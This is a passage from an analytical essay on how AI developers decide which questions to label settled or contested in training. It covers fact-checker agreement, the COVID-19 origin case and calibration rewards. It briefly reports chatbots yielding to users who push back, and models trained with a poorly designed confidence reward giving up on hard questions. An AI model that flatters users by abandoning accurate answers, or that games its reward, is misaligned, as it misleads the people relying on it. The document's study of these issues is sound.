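Campaigners have influenced developers too. In 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI. He was right about the original error, which evidence could settle, but as an adviser he could also influence how the AI handles questions on which he has strong political views. The same year, the Anti-Defamation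 League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported that four leading models showed bias against Jews and Israel. Meta objected to its use of multiple-choice questions, which don't reflect how people normally use chatbots.

These cases suggest that a developer should judge a complaint by its evidence, whoever makes it. A complaint that identifies a false statement or unequal treatment of similar requests gives the developer something to check. If the only objection is that an answer offends one side, the complaint shows only disapproval, and many people may disapprove of a correct answer.

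### Governments that act as fact-checkers

Some governments have tried to decide which claims count as false. In 2023, India's government adopted a rule that let it set up a unit to identify false online content about its own work. The Bombay High Court struck down the rule in 2024. Russia's state news agency, TASS, helped launch the Global Fact-Checking Network in 2025. Its name resembles that of the independent International Fact-Checking Network.

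Such organisations could mislead a developer that relies on fact-checkers to decide what is settled. If the developer only counted verdicts, a government could make a well-supported report look disputed by having its own fact-checkers reject it, or make an official claim look settled by having them endorse it. A developer can reduce the risk by looking at the evidence behind each verdict, though this again takes more work than counting.

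China's rules for public AI services put more direct pressure on developers. Since 2023 they have required companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to improve the accuracy of what their models write. When the two requirements conflict, as they could on the events in Tiananmen Square in 1989, a developer has a strong reason to keep its model from giving a plain factual answer. The American order covers only government purchases, so a developer in the United States can decline a federal contract and keep selling its model to everyone else. American officials are also alert to foreign pressure, and the budget office's optional questions include whether a company has changed a model to comply with another government's regulations.

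### Whether anyone has targeted a training label

None of these cases shows anyone disputing a claim in order to change its label in AI training. Such a case would be hard for outsiders to find, because developers don't appear to publish which claims they label as contested. A researcher therefore couldn't see when a label changed or connect the change to a campaign. This secrecy also hinders campaigners, because they can't tell whether their efforts have worked.

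Ratings on X already offer a less direct way to influence a model. CN Grok, one of the models that write notes for X's own system, received extra training on Community Notes data. Anyone who organises votes against a note may therefore affect what such a model later learns, perhaps without intending to. X has not disclosed what that training rewarded, so the size of any effect is unknown.

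## The opposite mistake of calling an open question settled

A developer worried about manufactured disputes could label as few questions contested as possible. Campaigns would then gain less from shifting a poll or organising hostile ratings. But the developer would also write reference answers for questions that the evidence leaves open, and a verifier would reward the model for sounding sure about them.

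### The case for using the contested label freely

The best argument for using the "contested" label freely is that a model can still give the right answer when that label is wrong, but not when a "settled" label is wrong. If raters prefer the accurate answer to a question labelled contested, the model will keep giving it. But if the developer has set a single figure as the reference answer for how much the planet will warm when carbon dioxide doubles, training will make the model less likely to give an honest range, whatever raters would have thought of it.

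This mistake is also hard to notice. Once all the model's answers repeat the reference answer, the developer sees a perfect score whether the reference is right or wrong. Preference judgments at least leave a record of disagreement that someone can investigate later.

Many factual claims are too vague for anyone to check. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2025) had eight experts examine 1,230 claims from 29 datasets used to build misinformation detectors. The experts agreed that they could not assess at least half of the claims without looking for more information. In most of the datasets, more than a quarter of the claims were impossible to assess even with a web search. For example, nobody can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator it means. A developer who used the datasets' verdicts on such claims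 as reference answers would train the model to guess.

Experts also disagree about claims they can check. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts' agreement on whether claims were factual was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement came from how strictly they applied the standard, not from different views of the facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could read the same evidence and disagree about whether it was enough for "most".

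These arguments work best for new, vague or technical claims. But a vague claim needs clearer wording, because a contested label would reward whichever reading raters liked. The first argument also depends on raters preferring the truth, and that preference is least certain on questions that divide them politically.

### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

Facebook treated a question about the origin of COVID-19 as settled and later reversed its position. On 8 February 2021, it added the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to the list of false claims it would remove from Facebook and Instagram. It announced this in an update to Rosen (2020), *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a running post by its vice-president for integrity. Facebook called the listed claims "debunked" and said it had consulted leading health organisations, including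 the World Health Organization. It also warned that it might remove groups, pages and accounts that kept sharing them.

On 26 May, 107 days later, Facebook stopped removing the claim that the virus was man-made. It cited "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and said it had consulted public health experts.

An engineered virus would have to come from a laboratory, but a laboratory can also leak a natural virus that its staff collected from animals. If someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the virus was engineered and a 25% chance that it was natural but escaped from a laboratory, they should put the chance of a laboratory origin at 30%. Evidence against engineering, such as the virus's genetic sequence, could reduce the 5% to almost nothing without ruling out the escape of a natural virus.

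Facebook's February list named only the man-made claim, so the removal rule as written didn't cover a post about a natural virus escaping from a laboratory. Facebook left other claims about COVID-19 to outside fact-checkers, and would label posts they rated false and show them to fewer people. Moderators may not always have distinguished the man-made claim from the leak claim. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) missed this distinction when it described the policy as a ban on posts suggesting that the virus had emerged from a laboratory. A developer who confused the two claims could use evidence against the virus being engineered to write "no" as the reference answer to a question about a leak.

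When Facebook stopped removing posts that called the coronavirus man-made, it cited investigations, not new evidence, so the reversal doesn't show that the claim was true or even likely. Cyprus Mail's *Facebook no longer removes posts calling the coronavirus man made* (2021) reports that the change came as President Biden announced he had ordered aides to find the origin of the virus. According to WTTW's *Facebook Won’t Remove Posts Claiming COVID-19 is Human-Made*, pressure to investigate a possible laboratory origin was growing worldwide.

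"Debunked" was too strong a word while nobody had established where the virus came from. That is true even if Facebook later gave in to politics, as a critic could argue because governments can open investigations for political reasons. Facebook could have called the claim unsupported, which would have been easier to defend and would have needed no correction when the investigations continued.

The February list also included the claim that vaccines cause autism, and the May announcement did not change that. Facebook had consulted health authorities about both claims. Researchers had been testing the autism claim for more than two decades but had been studying the origin of COVID-19 for only about a year. A developer that consults authorities can therefore get a reliable reference answer on one question and a premature one on another.

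### How often fact-checkers agree

Developers could also take reference answers from professional fact-checkers, but scholars dispute how reliable these are. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticised fact-checkers for giving one verdict to a statement that contains several facts, and for rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They thought fact-checkers did this because they assumed that facts are never open to interpretation, which leaves no room for genuine political debate about them.

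Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that they had drawn on organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also argued that agreement among fact-checkers was a sign of accuracy. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* puts agreement on advertisements from the 2012 campaign at 95–100%, depending on which organisations it compares, or about two disagreements in 97 claims.

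In a rejoinder, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) objected that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. The objection has some merit, since people with the same bias can make the same mistake. But a shared bias should also produce agreement on vague political claims, where it has more room to affect the verdict, and later research found that fact-checkers agreed least on those claims.

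Three of these later studies compared pairs of fact-checkers. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) also compared PolitiFact with the Post, but on Donald Trump's statements during his first term.

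| Study | Overlap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lim | 77 statements that both had checked | Cohen's kappa of 0.52 in the working paper |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 matching claims | Identical ratings for 69.6%; one direct contradiction |
| Markowitz and colleagues | 77.4% of 513 statements that PolitiFact rated half true or worse | Ratings of severity correlated at 0.45; nearly complete agreement on true or false |

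Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters because fact-checkers mostly choose doubtful claims. If two of them each rated 80% of claims false at random, they would agree 68% of the time. The very high figures for campaign advertisements may partly reflect this. According to Poynter (2017), Amazeen also counted every degree of inaccuracy as the same verdict, because the organisations' scales don't match.

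Kappa was 0.52 in the 2017 version of Lim's paper. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) reproduces the abstract of that version. In the published version, Lim reports that the two organisations did fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but agreed much less on statements in the "Half True" or "Mostly False" range.

Lee and colleagues examined the 228 claims on which Snopes and PolitiFact gave different ratings. They attributed 98 to differences between the rating scales, 59 to a difference in focus, 57 to claims that weren't quite the same and 13 to timing. The verdicts contradicted each other in the remaining case, because the two organisations disagreed about whom a politician meant by "anyone".

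Lee and colleagues are probably right that agreement was high, but the way they matched claims weakens their evidence. They used software, and when they tested it on Lim's data, a quarter of the pairs it matched were not the same claim. They describe checking by hand only the pairs with different ratings, so some of the agreement may be between verdicts on different claims.

They also attribute some of the differences to timing, and such differences would matter a great deal for a contested label. On 9 April 2021, Snopes gave an "Unproven" rating to a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated it "False" three days later. Neither organisation thought the claim had good support, but a developer would treat the question as open if they followed Snopes and as settled if they followed PolitiFact.

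Markowitz and colleagues found that only one of the 64 statements PolitiFact rated "true" or "mostly true" appeared in the Post's collection of false and misleading statements. This is good evidence against the idea that fact-checkers regularly reach opposite verdicts. But the collection left out statements the Post considered true, so the comparison could not directly measure agreement on those.

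Agreement among fact-checkers also varies by topic. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* describes a 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser in which fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) tested Uscinski and Butler's complaints on a random sample of 858 PolitiFact articles. In 33% of them, PolitiFact gave a single rating to a statement that contained several claims. In 11%, it rated something Nieminen and Sankari considered uncheckable, such as a prediction or a vague remark. They still concluded that PolitiFact did well in general. The complaints therefore identify real faults in a sizeable minority of fact-checks, but they don't justify ignoring the rest. A plain "false" on a single, clear claim is a good reference answer for a developer to use, but a "half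 true" on a statement with two claims leaves it unclear which one is true.

### Truthfulness data and political lean

Even accurate reference answers can affect how a model scores statements on other subjects. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then tested them on political opinions. The experiment is old and used small models, but developers who train on settled facts still face the question of whether that training changes how their models score political opinions.

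Researchers trained models of three sizes on each of four collections of facts and falsehoods: statements from Wikipedia, science questions, TruthfulQA, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. They then used the trained models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three public reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

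The political lean of the models trained on facts varied by topic. They scored left-leaning statements about labour unions about 0.23 points higher than right-leaning ones. Right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty, by about 0.15 points, and on taxes, by about 0.03. These figures come from adding up the terms in Fulay and colleagues' statistical analysis.

Perhaps the evidence supports the left more often when the parties disagree about facts. The researcher Thilo Hagendorff goes further, arguing that models trained to be honest and harmless must lean left because accuracy and preventing harm are ideals closely associated with the left. The first idea could help explain the scores on climate change. Neither idea explains why the models preferred right-leaning statements about the death penalty, which is largely a value question that a collection of science facts can't answer.

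Political material in the training data doesn't explain much of the lean either. Fulay and colleagues found such material in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other collections, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also tested whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style, using a simple model trained only on short sequences of words. That model showed a similar lean for the facts that language models had written, but not for the other three collections.

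Models can also learn shortcuts from the labels. Thibault and colleagues found a dataset of social media posts in which nearly every post that mentioned a politician was labeled "false", so a model could score well just by detecting politicians' names. The Wikipedia collection that Fulay and colleagues used passed the same check for telltale words, so this kind of shortcut is a less likely explanation for their results.

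The models may also have learned to associate factual-sounding language with some political positions from the large amount of text they were trained on earlier. This would fit the stronger lean in larger models, which can learn more from that text. Or the problem could lie in the test, because GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more reasonable. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. Repeating the test with current reward models, and with statements written by people who hold each view, would help distinguish between these two explanations.

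The experiment suggests that rewarding correct answers about science can change how a model scores opinions that have no correct answer. The model could then treat a value question almost as if it were settled, even though nobody had labelled it that way. The experiment doesn't show that factual training data are biased or that the left is correct more often. Relabelling the science questions as contested would be a poor remedy, because the model would no longer be rewarded for correct answers and might have just as strong a political lean.

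### When the answer key is in dispute

A test of political falsehoods depends on someone deciding which claims are false. In August 2026, the research group Just Facts published a test of four chatbots. Its president, James Agresti, describes the test in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance*. Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to draw out a falsehood common on the left or on the right. It aimed for questions where "no informed person can honestly deny the correct answer". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

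| Chatbot | Questions about falsehoods from the right | Questions about falsehoods from the left |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. If the answer key is right, that gap is evidence against the idea that chatbots lean left only because they are accurate. Just Facts fixed its method before asking the questions, and it published both the questions and its answers, so outsiders can check each answer. It asked five people with doctorates to review the study, and the four who replied were favourable. Because Just Facts chose the reviewers, their approval is weaker support than an independent check of the answers.

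One question was whether inflation-adjusted government funding per American college student had increased or decreased since 2000. Just Facts' answer is that it increased by 31%. Agresti says Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders claimed it had fallen because they counted state and local money but not federal money. "Government funding" normally includes federal money, so Just Facts' answer is reasonable, though someone still has to decide whether funding includes, for example, federal student loans. A chatbot that answered "decreased" would be wrong about the question as written, but it might be repeating an accurate figure for state and local spending.

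Another question was how many households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day". The answer key gives less than 1%, based on a figure of 0.19%, and all four chatbots agreed. The share over a whole year could be much larger. For example, if 1% of households had a child who went hungry on 69 days each year, the daily average would be 0.19%. The US Department of Agriculture also reports food insecurity, a broader measure that includes households that struggled to afford enough food at some point in the year. The question's precise wording makes the answer checkable, but a correct answer doesn't show that larger estimates of hardship are false.

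The clearest problem is in a follow-up question outside the original 100. Just Facts asked Claude whether the total death rate in the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines was higher in the vaccine group or the placebo group. Claude answered "Vaccine", which Agresti classed as a falsehood from the right. The correct answer, according to Just Facts, is "About the same", but it also reports that the rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group. Only about 0.1% of each group died, so the difference is roughly 11 deaths per 10,000 people compared with 10, which could easily be chance. "About the same" is therefore the better summary of what the trials showed, but a verifier with this answer key would give 0 to "Vaccine", which is literally correct by Just Facts' own figures.

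Claude had added that the difference was not statistically significant and that "overwhelming real-world evidence" had later reversed it. Agresti classed the second point as a falsehood from the left, arguing that such evidence can fail to account for other differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. "Reversed" was a poor word, since the trials had found no reliable difference to reverse. But with so few deaths, the trials couldn't show whether the vaccines saved lives overall, so researchers had good reason to look at later evidence too. Agresti treats a dispute about how to weigh two kinds of evidence as settled. Claude gave way when challenged, but chatbots often agree with users who push back, so this is weak evidence that Agresti was right.

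A May 2026 study with different questions found a similar pattern. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked the same four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. When answers were biased, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Grok also made the most factual errors about elections, in nearly 52% of its answers. Agreement between two tests with different answer keys makes the direction of the lean more credible, but its size still depends on the questions and on who wrote the answer key.

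### How sure a developer needs to be

Some questions will be close calls under any test for whether a question is contested, and the developer then has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a question is truly settled, $F$ the harm from false balance (calling a settled question contested), and $S$ the harm from false settlement (calling an open question settled). Assume for simplicity that a correct label does no harm and a wrong one always does its full harm.

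If the developer labels the question contested, the label is wrong with probability $p$, so the expected cost is $pF$. If the developer labels it settled, the label is wrong with probability $1-p$, and the expected cost is $(1-p)S$. The contested label is the better choice when

$$pF < (1-p)S$$

Adding $pS$ to both sides gives $p(F+S) < S$, so the rule is to label the question contested when

$$p < \frac{S}{F+S}$$

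Suppose two people have read the same evidence about a question and both put $p$ at 0.60. One thinks false settlement is four times as bad as false balance, and the other thinks false balance is three times as bad as false settlement.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of false balance, $F$ | 1 | 3 |
| Cost of false settlement, $S$ | 4 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Expected cost of labelling it contested | 0.60 | 1.80 |
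| Expected cost of labelling it settled | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Better label | Contested | Settled |

Two labelers can agree completely about the evidence and still choose different labels because they disagree about whether it does more harm to call a settled question contested or an open one settled. Each may then suspect the other of misreading the science. The experts in *NewsBench* were doing a different task, but they too disagreed mostly about how strict to be.

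If $p$ were 0.30, the second person's threshold would lead them to label the question settled even though they believed it was probably open. A company might use such a low threshold during a pandemic, when false balance about vaccines could lead to deaths. But a mistaken belief about where a virus came from doesn't directly stop anyone from getting vaccinated, so a company that used the same threshold for both subjects would risk wrongly calling the origin settled, with much less to gain.

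It is also easy to confuse $p$ with the probability that a claim is true. Someone might be 90% sure that the COVID-19 virus was not man-made but see only a 30% chance that the evidence is strong enough to call the question settled. Using 0.90 for $p$ would produce a settled label under both people's thresholds, while the correct value, 0.30, produces a contested label under the first person's threshold.

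The formula can also account for the argument that a contested label still lets raters reward the right answer. If they do so on half of the settled questions that a developer wrongly labels contested, the expected harm from false balance halves, and the thresholds rise from 0.80 to 0.89 and from 0.25 to 0.40. If raters nearly always prefer the both-sides answer, the thresholds barely change.

Anyone who wants a different label can therefore argue about the evidence, how bad each kind of mistake is, or how raters will behave. Political pressure can affect how bad a mistake is, for example by making one kind worse for the company than for the people who use its model. Under the original assumptions, new evidence would end the disagreement between the two people only if it moved $p$ above 0.80 or below 0.25.

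## Ways to limit both mistakes

When developers give a whole question a single yes-or-no label, steps to avoid false balance tend to make false settlement more likely, and vice versa. Other ways of labelling questions could reduce one mistake with a smaller increase in the other. Some have long been used outside AI, but most are still only proposals for AI training.

### Splitting a mixed question

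Suppose a user asks, "Is a carbon tax a good way to deal with climate change?" The question as a whole looks like a matter of opinion. If a developer sends all of it to preference judgment, raters may reward an answer that gets the economics wrong. The developer could instead split it into parts:

| Part of the question | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Would the tax reduce emissions? | Verifier; the reference is yes, by an amount that depends on the rate |
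| Would it cost less than fuel-economy rules for cars? | Verifier; the reference is yes, as 93% of the economists in Koehler's example agreed |
| Would poorer households lose money? | Verifier; the reference is that it depends on how the government spends the revenue |
| Are the benefits worth the costs, and who should pay? | Preference judgment |

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose a similar method for judging what AI systems say. An evaluator would first identify the claims in a statement, then check each claim in the context of the earlier ones. They suggest keeping the steps separate so that all evaluators check the same claims and outsiders can see where a judgement went wrong.

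They also suggest scoring an ambiguous claim by how readers are likely to understand it. Suppose an answer says that carbon taxes hurt the poor, and 70% of readers would take this to mean before any rebate, while 30% would take it to mean after a rebate. If the claim's accuracy is 0.9 on the first reading and 0.2 on the second, it scores $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$. These numbers are invented, and a developer would need to test readers to get real ones.

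The developer then has to combine the scores. Suppose one answer gets all three factual parts right and has an approval score of 0.5, while another gets two right and has an approval score of 0.9. Adding the share of correct facts to the approval score gives 1.5 for the first answer and 1.57 for the second, so the answer with the error scores higher. The developer can prevent this by counting approval only when every factual part is correct, which cuts the second answer's score to 0.67. The verifier must also require the facts to be present, or the model could pass by leaving them out.

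Raters who dislike an accurate factual paragraph may still mark down the whole answer. Showing them only answers with the same factual paragraph would help. Campaigners could also argue over which facts belong on the list, or insist that the factual part of a question is really about values.

Researchers already measure answers by splitting them into claims, as ConflictScore does, but splitting the reward within a single political question is still a proposal.

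### Grading the evidence

Splitting doesn't help when a purely factual question has strong but incomplete evidence. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a two-way label affected one training set for misinformation detectors. The developers sorted fact-checkers' verdicts into "factual", "misinformation" and "other", counting "half true" as misinformation. They then dropped the "other" group, which held the inconclusive verdicts, so no claims were labelled open. About 95% of the roughly 13,000 remaining claims were labelled misinformation.

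The IPCC uses a finer scale, rating the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. It combines the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. Rating evidence and agreement separately helps identify claims that experts agree on but no one has yet tested well.

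In its 2021 report, the IPCC said it is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. Its best estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C. Its 2013 report had given a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C and no best estimate. A developer could use such findings as reference answers. A verifier would reward a plain yes when the question is whether humans have warmed the planet, and the likely range when the question is how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. It would give no reward to answers that claimed an exact figure or said that nobody knows.

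Campaigners would also gain less from each success if labels were graded. Moving a finding from "virtually certain" to "very likely" changes only how firmly the model should state it, whereas labeling it contested removes the whole reward for being correct. But a graded scale has more boundaries to dispute, and outsiders may not notice a series of small changes.

The IPCC's scale has been in use for years and has known weaknesses. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers often take "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intends, and that printing the numbers beside the words helps. The IPCC also relies on years of work by hundreds of scientists, and most subjects have no comparable body. Governments can still influence the wording because they approve the summary for policymakers line by line, although the scientists must agree that it matches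 the full report. No developer appears to have documented using the scale as a training label.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also have the model state how confident it is and reward it for getting that right. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between a stated probability and what happened. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the ordinary reward for a correct answer:

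$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose a model answers 60% of a certain kind of question correctly. If it always claims to be 90% sure, it earns 0.99 for a correct answer and −0.81 for a wrong one, an average of $0.6 \times 0.99 - 0.4 \times 0.81 = 0.27$. Other levels of confidence give these averages:

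| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |

If the model is right with probability $p$ and states confidence $q$, its average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest when $q$ equals $p$, so the model does best by stating its true success rate. The maximum, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model still gains by getting more answers right. With an ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that is right 60% of the time would earn 0.6 on average, however sure it claimed to be.

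Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| Training | Error on the same kind of question | Error on six other tests |
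|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and honest confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on the first kind of question hardly changed, at 63.0% with the ordinary reward and 62.1% with the new one. Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty, without changing its reward, reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Even the model trained with the new reward sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that couldn't both be true. On the origin of COVID-19, a model with this fault could give one user an 80% probability of an animal source and another user an 80% probability of a laboratory leak.

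The exact formula matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested what happens when the penalty is twice as large. A model with a 40% chance of being right then earns an average of −0.08 if it tries to answer correctly and states its true confidence. It earns 0, a better score, if it gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and states zero confidence. A small model trained this way got 9.6% of the hardest questions in one set right, compared with 21.0% under the ordinary reward. When Tan and colleagues rewarded confidence alone, accuracy fell almost to zero. A badly designed reward could therefore teach a model to give up on the questions where the evidence is least clear.

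Models also remain less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) had models rate their confidence in both their reasoning and their final answer. After training on maths, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.17 on other subjects, compared with 0.22 using the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards* and 0.48 with an ordinary reward. An error of 0.17 is still large if people use the model to judge how sure to be about a vaccine. The models in these three studies had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

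All these methods need an answer key. Even *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which trains a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already given, bases the reward on whether that answer was correct. Nobody can supply a key for the origin of COVID-19. A developer could train the model on questions with known answers and hope that its honesty about uncertainty carries over, but the results on other subjects suggest that only part of it would. Errors in the key would also cause grading mistakes, which Tan and colleagues warn could affect the confidence a model learns to state.

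The Brier score also does little to stop a model from sounding unsure about settled facts. A model that says it is 90% sure that humans are warming the planet scores 0.99, compared with 1 for a model that says it is certain. But a reader of the first answer might reasonably conclude that there is a one-in-ten chance that humans aren't warming the planet. A developer would probably need to combine the score with a reference answer that requires plain wording.

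### Giving views their due weight

Wikipedia's rule of due weight requires editors to cover views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, regardless of their support among the public or editors. A view that very few sources support normally gets no space in a general article, so the article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth. The rule resembles the weight-of-evidence statements that some journalists use, but thousands of volunteers apply it and argue about it in public.

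An editor who thinks a Wikipedia article gives a view too much or too little space can raise it on the article's discussion page. If that doesn't settle the matter, anyone can invite other editors to comment, usually for about 30 days. An editor who wasn't involved then judges the result by how well the arguments fit the site's policies, not by counting votes. Fifty new accounts that repeat the same complaint should therefore have less influence than one editor with a good source. An elected Arbitration Committee can ban people who behave badly, but it doesn't decide what articles should say.

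Some evidence suggests that this works against false balance. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson found in 2023 that Wikipedia's articles on fringe ideas had shifted over the years from giving those ideas credibility to plainly calling them false. He argues that editors who favoured mainstream science won early disputes over what neutrality meant, and that many of their opponents then left or were banned. The same process could produce false settlement if the winning side were wrong, because fewer people would remain to object.

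People who can't change Wikipedia's rules can try to change which sources count as reliable. In 2017, editors decided the Daily Mail was generally unreliable and articles should mostly avoid citing it. In 2024, they made a similar decision about the Anti-Defamation League's statements on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. More than 40 Jewish organisations asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, to intervene, but the foundation leaves such decisions to volunteers. A ruling on one source can affect thousands of articles, so it is a more valuable target than any single sentence.

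A developer could write reference answers in the same way, from a published list of sources. No one has documented this being done in training. The developer would lack Wikipedia's volunteers, and reliable sources can all be wrong at the same time. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recall that for most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory as a conspiracy theory. A reference answer that followed those sources would have treated an open question as settled.

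### Surveying scientists

A developer could ask experts directly instead of inferring their opinion from published sources. The philosopher Peter Vickers has proposed a permanent international network for surveying scientists quickly. In a 2023 trial, he and his colleagues emailed 20,085 scientists in 12 countries to ask whether science had established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About 34% (6,807) replied. The trial showed that a large survey can be fast and repeatable, but it used an easy question and asked scientists from every field.

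Surveys can also produce a graded answer to an open question. In a survey published in 2024, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, asked 168 virologists and other experts where COVID-19 came from. On average, they put the probability of a natural origin at 77%. A developer could reward a model for saying that experts lean towards an animal source but aren't certain. The figure measures what experts believe, though, so it can't replace a verified answer.

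Campaigners could distort a survey by getting dissenters to reply. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 experts accept a finding and 30 reject it. If 30% of those who accept it (291 people) and all 30 who reject it reply, the survey will show about 91% agreement instead of 97%, and the finding will miss a 95% threshold. Researchers can reduce the problem by surveying a random sample from a defined field and following up with people who don't reply.

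### Protecting the labels from capture

Whoever turns this evidence into labels becomes a target for political pressure. Evans and colleagues worry most about this when they discuss standards of truth for AI. They describe how politicians could appoint sympathetic judges to a body that rules on which statements are true. Later judges might follow those rulings as precedents. If the body also used AI systems that had passed its own tests to help with new cases, the bias could last a long time. A developer faces a similar risk if it trains a verifier on old labels and then uses the verifier to suggest new ones.

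Their main safeguard is to let AI systems express almost any view with suitable caveats. In a training reward, this could mean accepting an answer that plainly states the accepted finding and then describes a minority view. They treat a ban on expressing some opinions, even with caveats, as a warning sign. Because caveats may not protect people from skilled deception, they suggest requiring a system to state the consensus whenever it disagrees with it. Too many caveats would irritate readers and make it harder to see which answers are really uncertain.

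Developers can also have one team label questions and another rate answers. If the same people do both, a rater who dislikes a finding can label it contested and then vote for the both-sides answer. Separate teams would make this harder, though they might still share the same politics or answer to the same manager.

Having several independent labelling bodies might also help, but Evans and colleagues point out that it gives someone more chances to capture one. If there are three bodies, each with a 10% chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is about 27%, but the chance that two or more are is only 2.8%. Three bodies are therefore safer than one if the developer follows the majority, but riskier if it can pick whichever verdict it likes. These figures assume that each capture is independent, which would not hold if a government pressured all three at once.

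### Publishing labels and reopening them

A public register would let outsiders find mistakes. An entry for one of the harder climate questions might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How much will the planet eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles? |
| Label | Factual; the evidence supports a range |
| Reference answer | Likely 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C |
| Reason | The IPCC's 2021 assessment of several kinds of evidence |
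| Next review | When the IPCC publishes its next assessment, or earlier if someone shows an error |

Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators explain at least some of their decisions in detail, mark many as provisional and keep reviewing them. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues want developers of misinformation detectors to document their choices, let outsiders challenge them and update labels when fact-checkers change their verdicts. PolitiFact, for example, withdrew its original verdict on the laboratory theory and called the claim "widely disputed". Anyone who had copied the old verdict into a training set would have kept the mistake unless they checked again. The project that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues studied has published its data-collection code, so part of this has been tried, but a register of contested labels for a chatbot is still a proposal.

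A drawback of publishing the labels is that it shows campaigners exactly which ones to attack. A rule that only new evidence can reopen a label would stop them from winning by repeating the same complaint. It would not stop a campaign like the tobacco industry's, which funded new studies, so the developer should also ask whether a new study changes the overall evidence, giving most weight to reviews that cover all the research.

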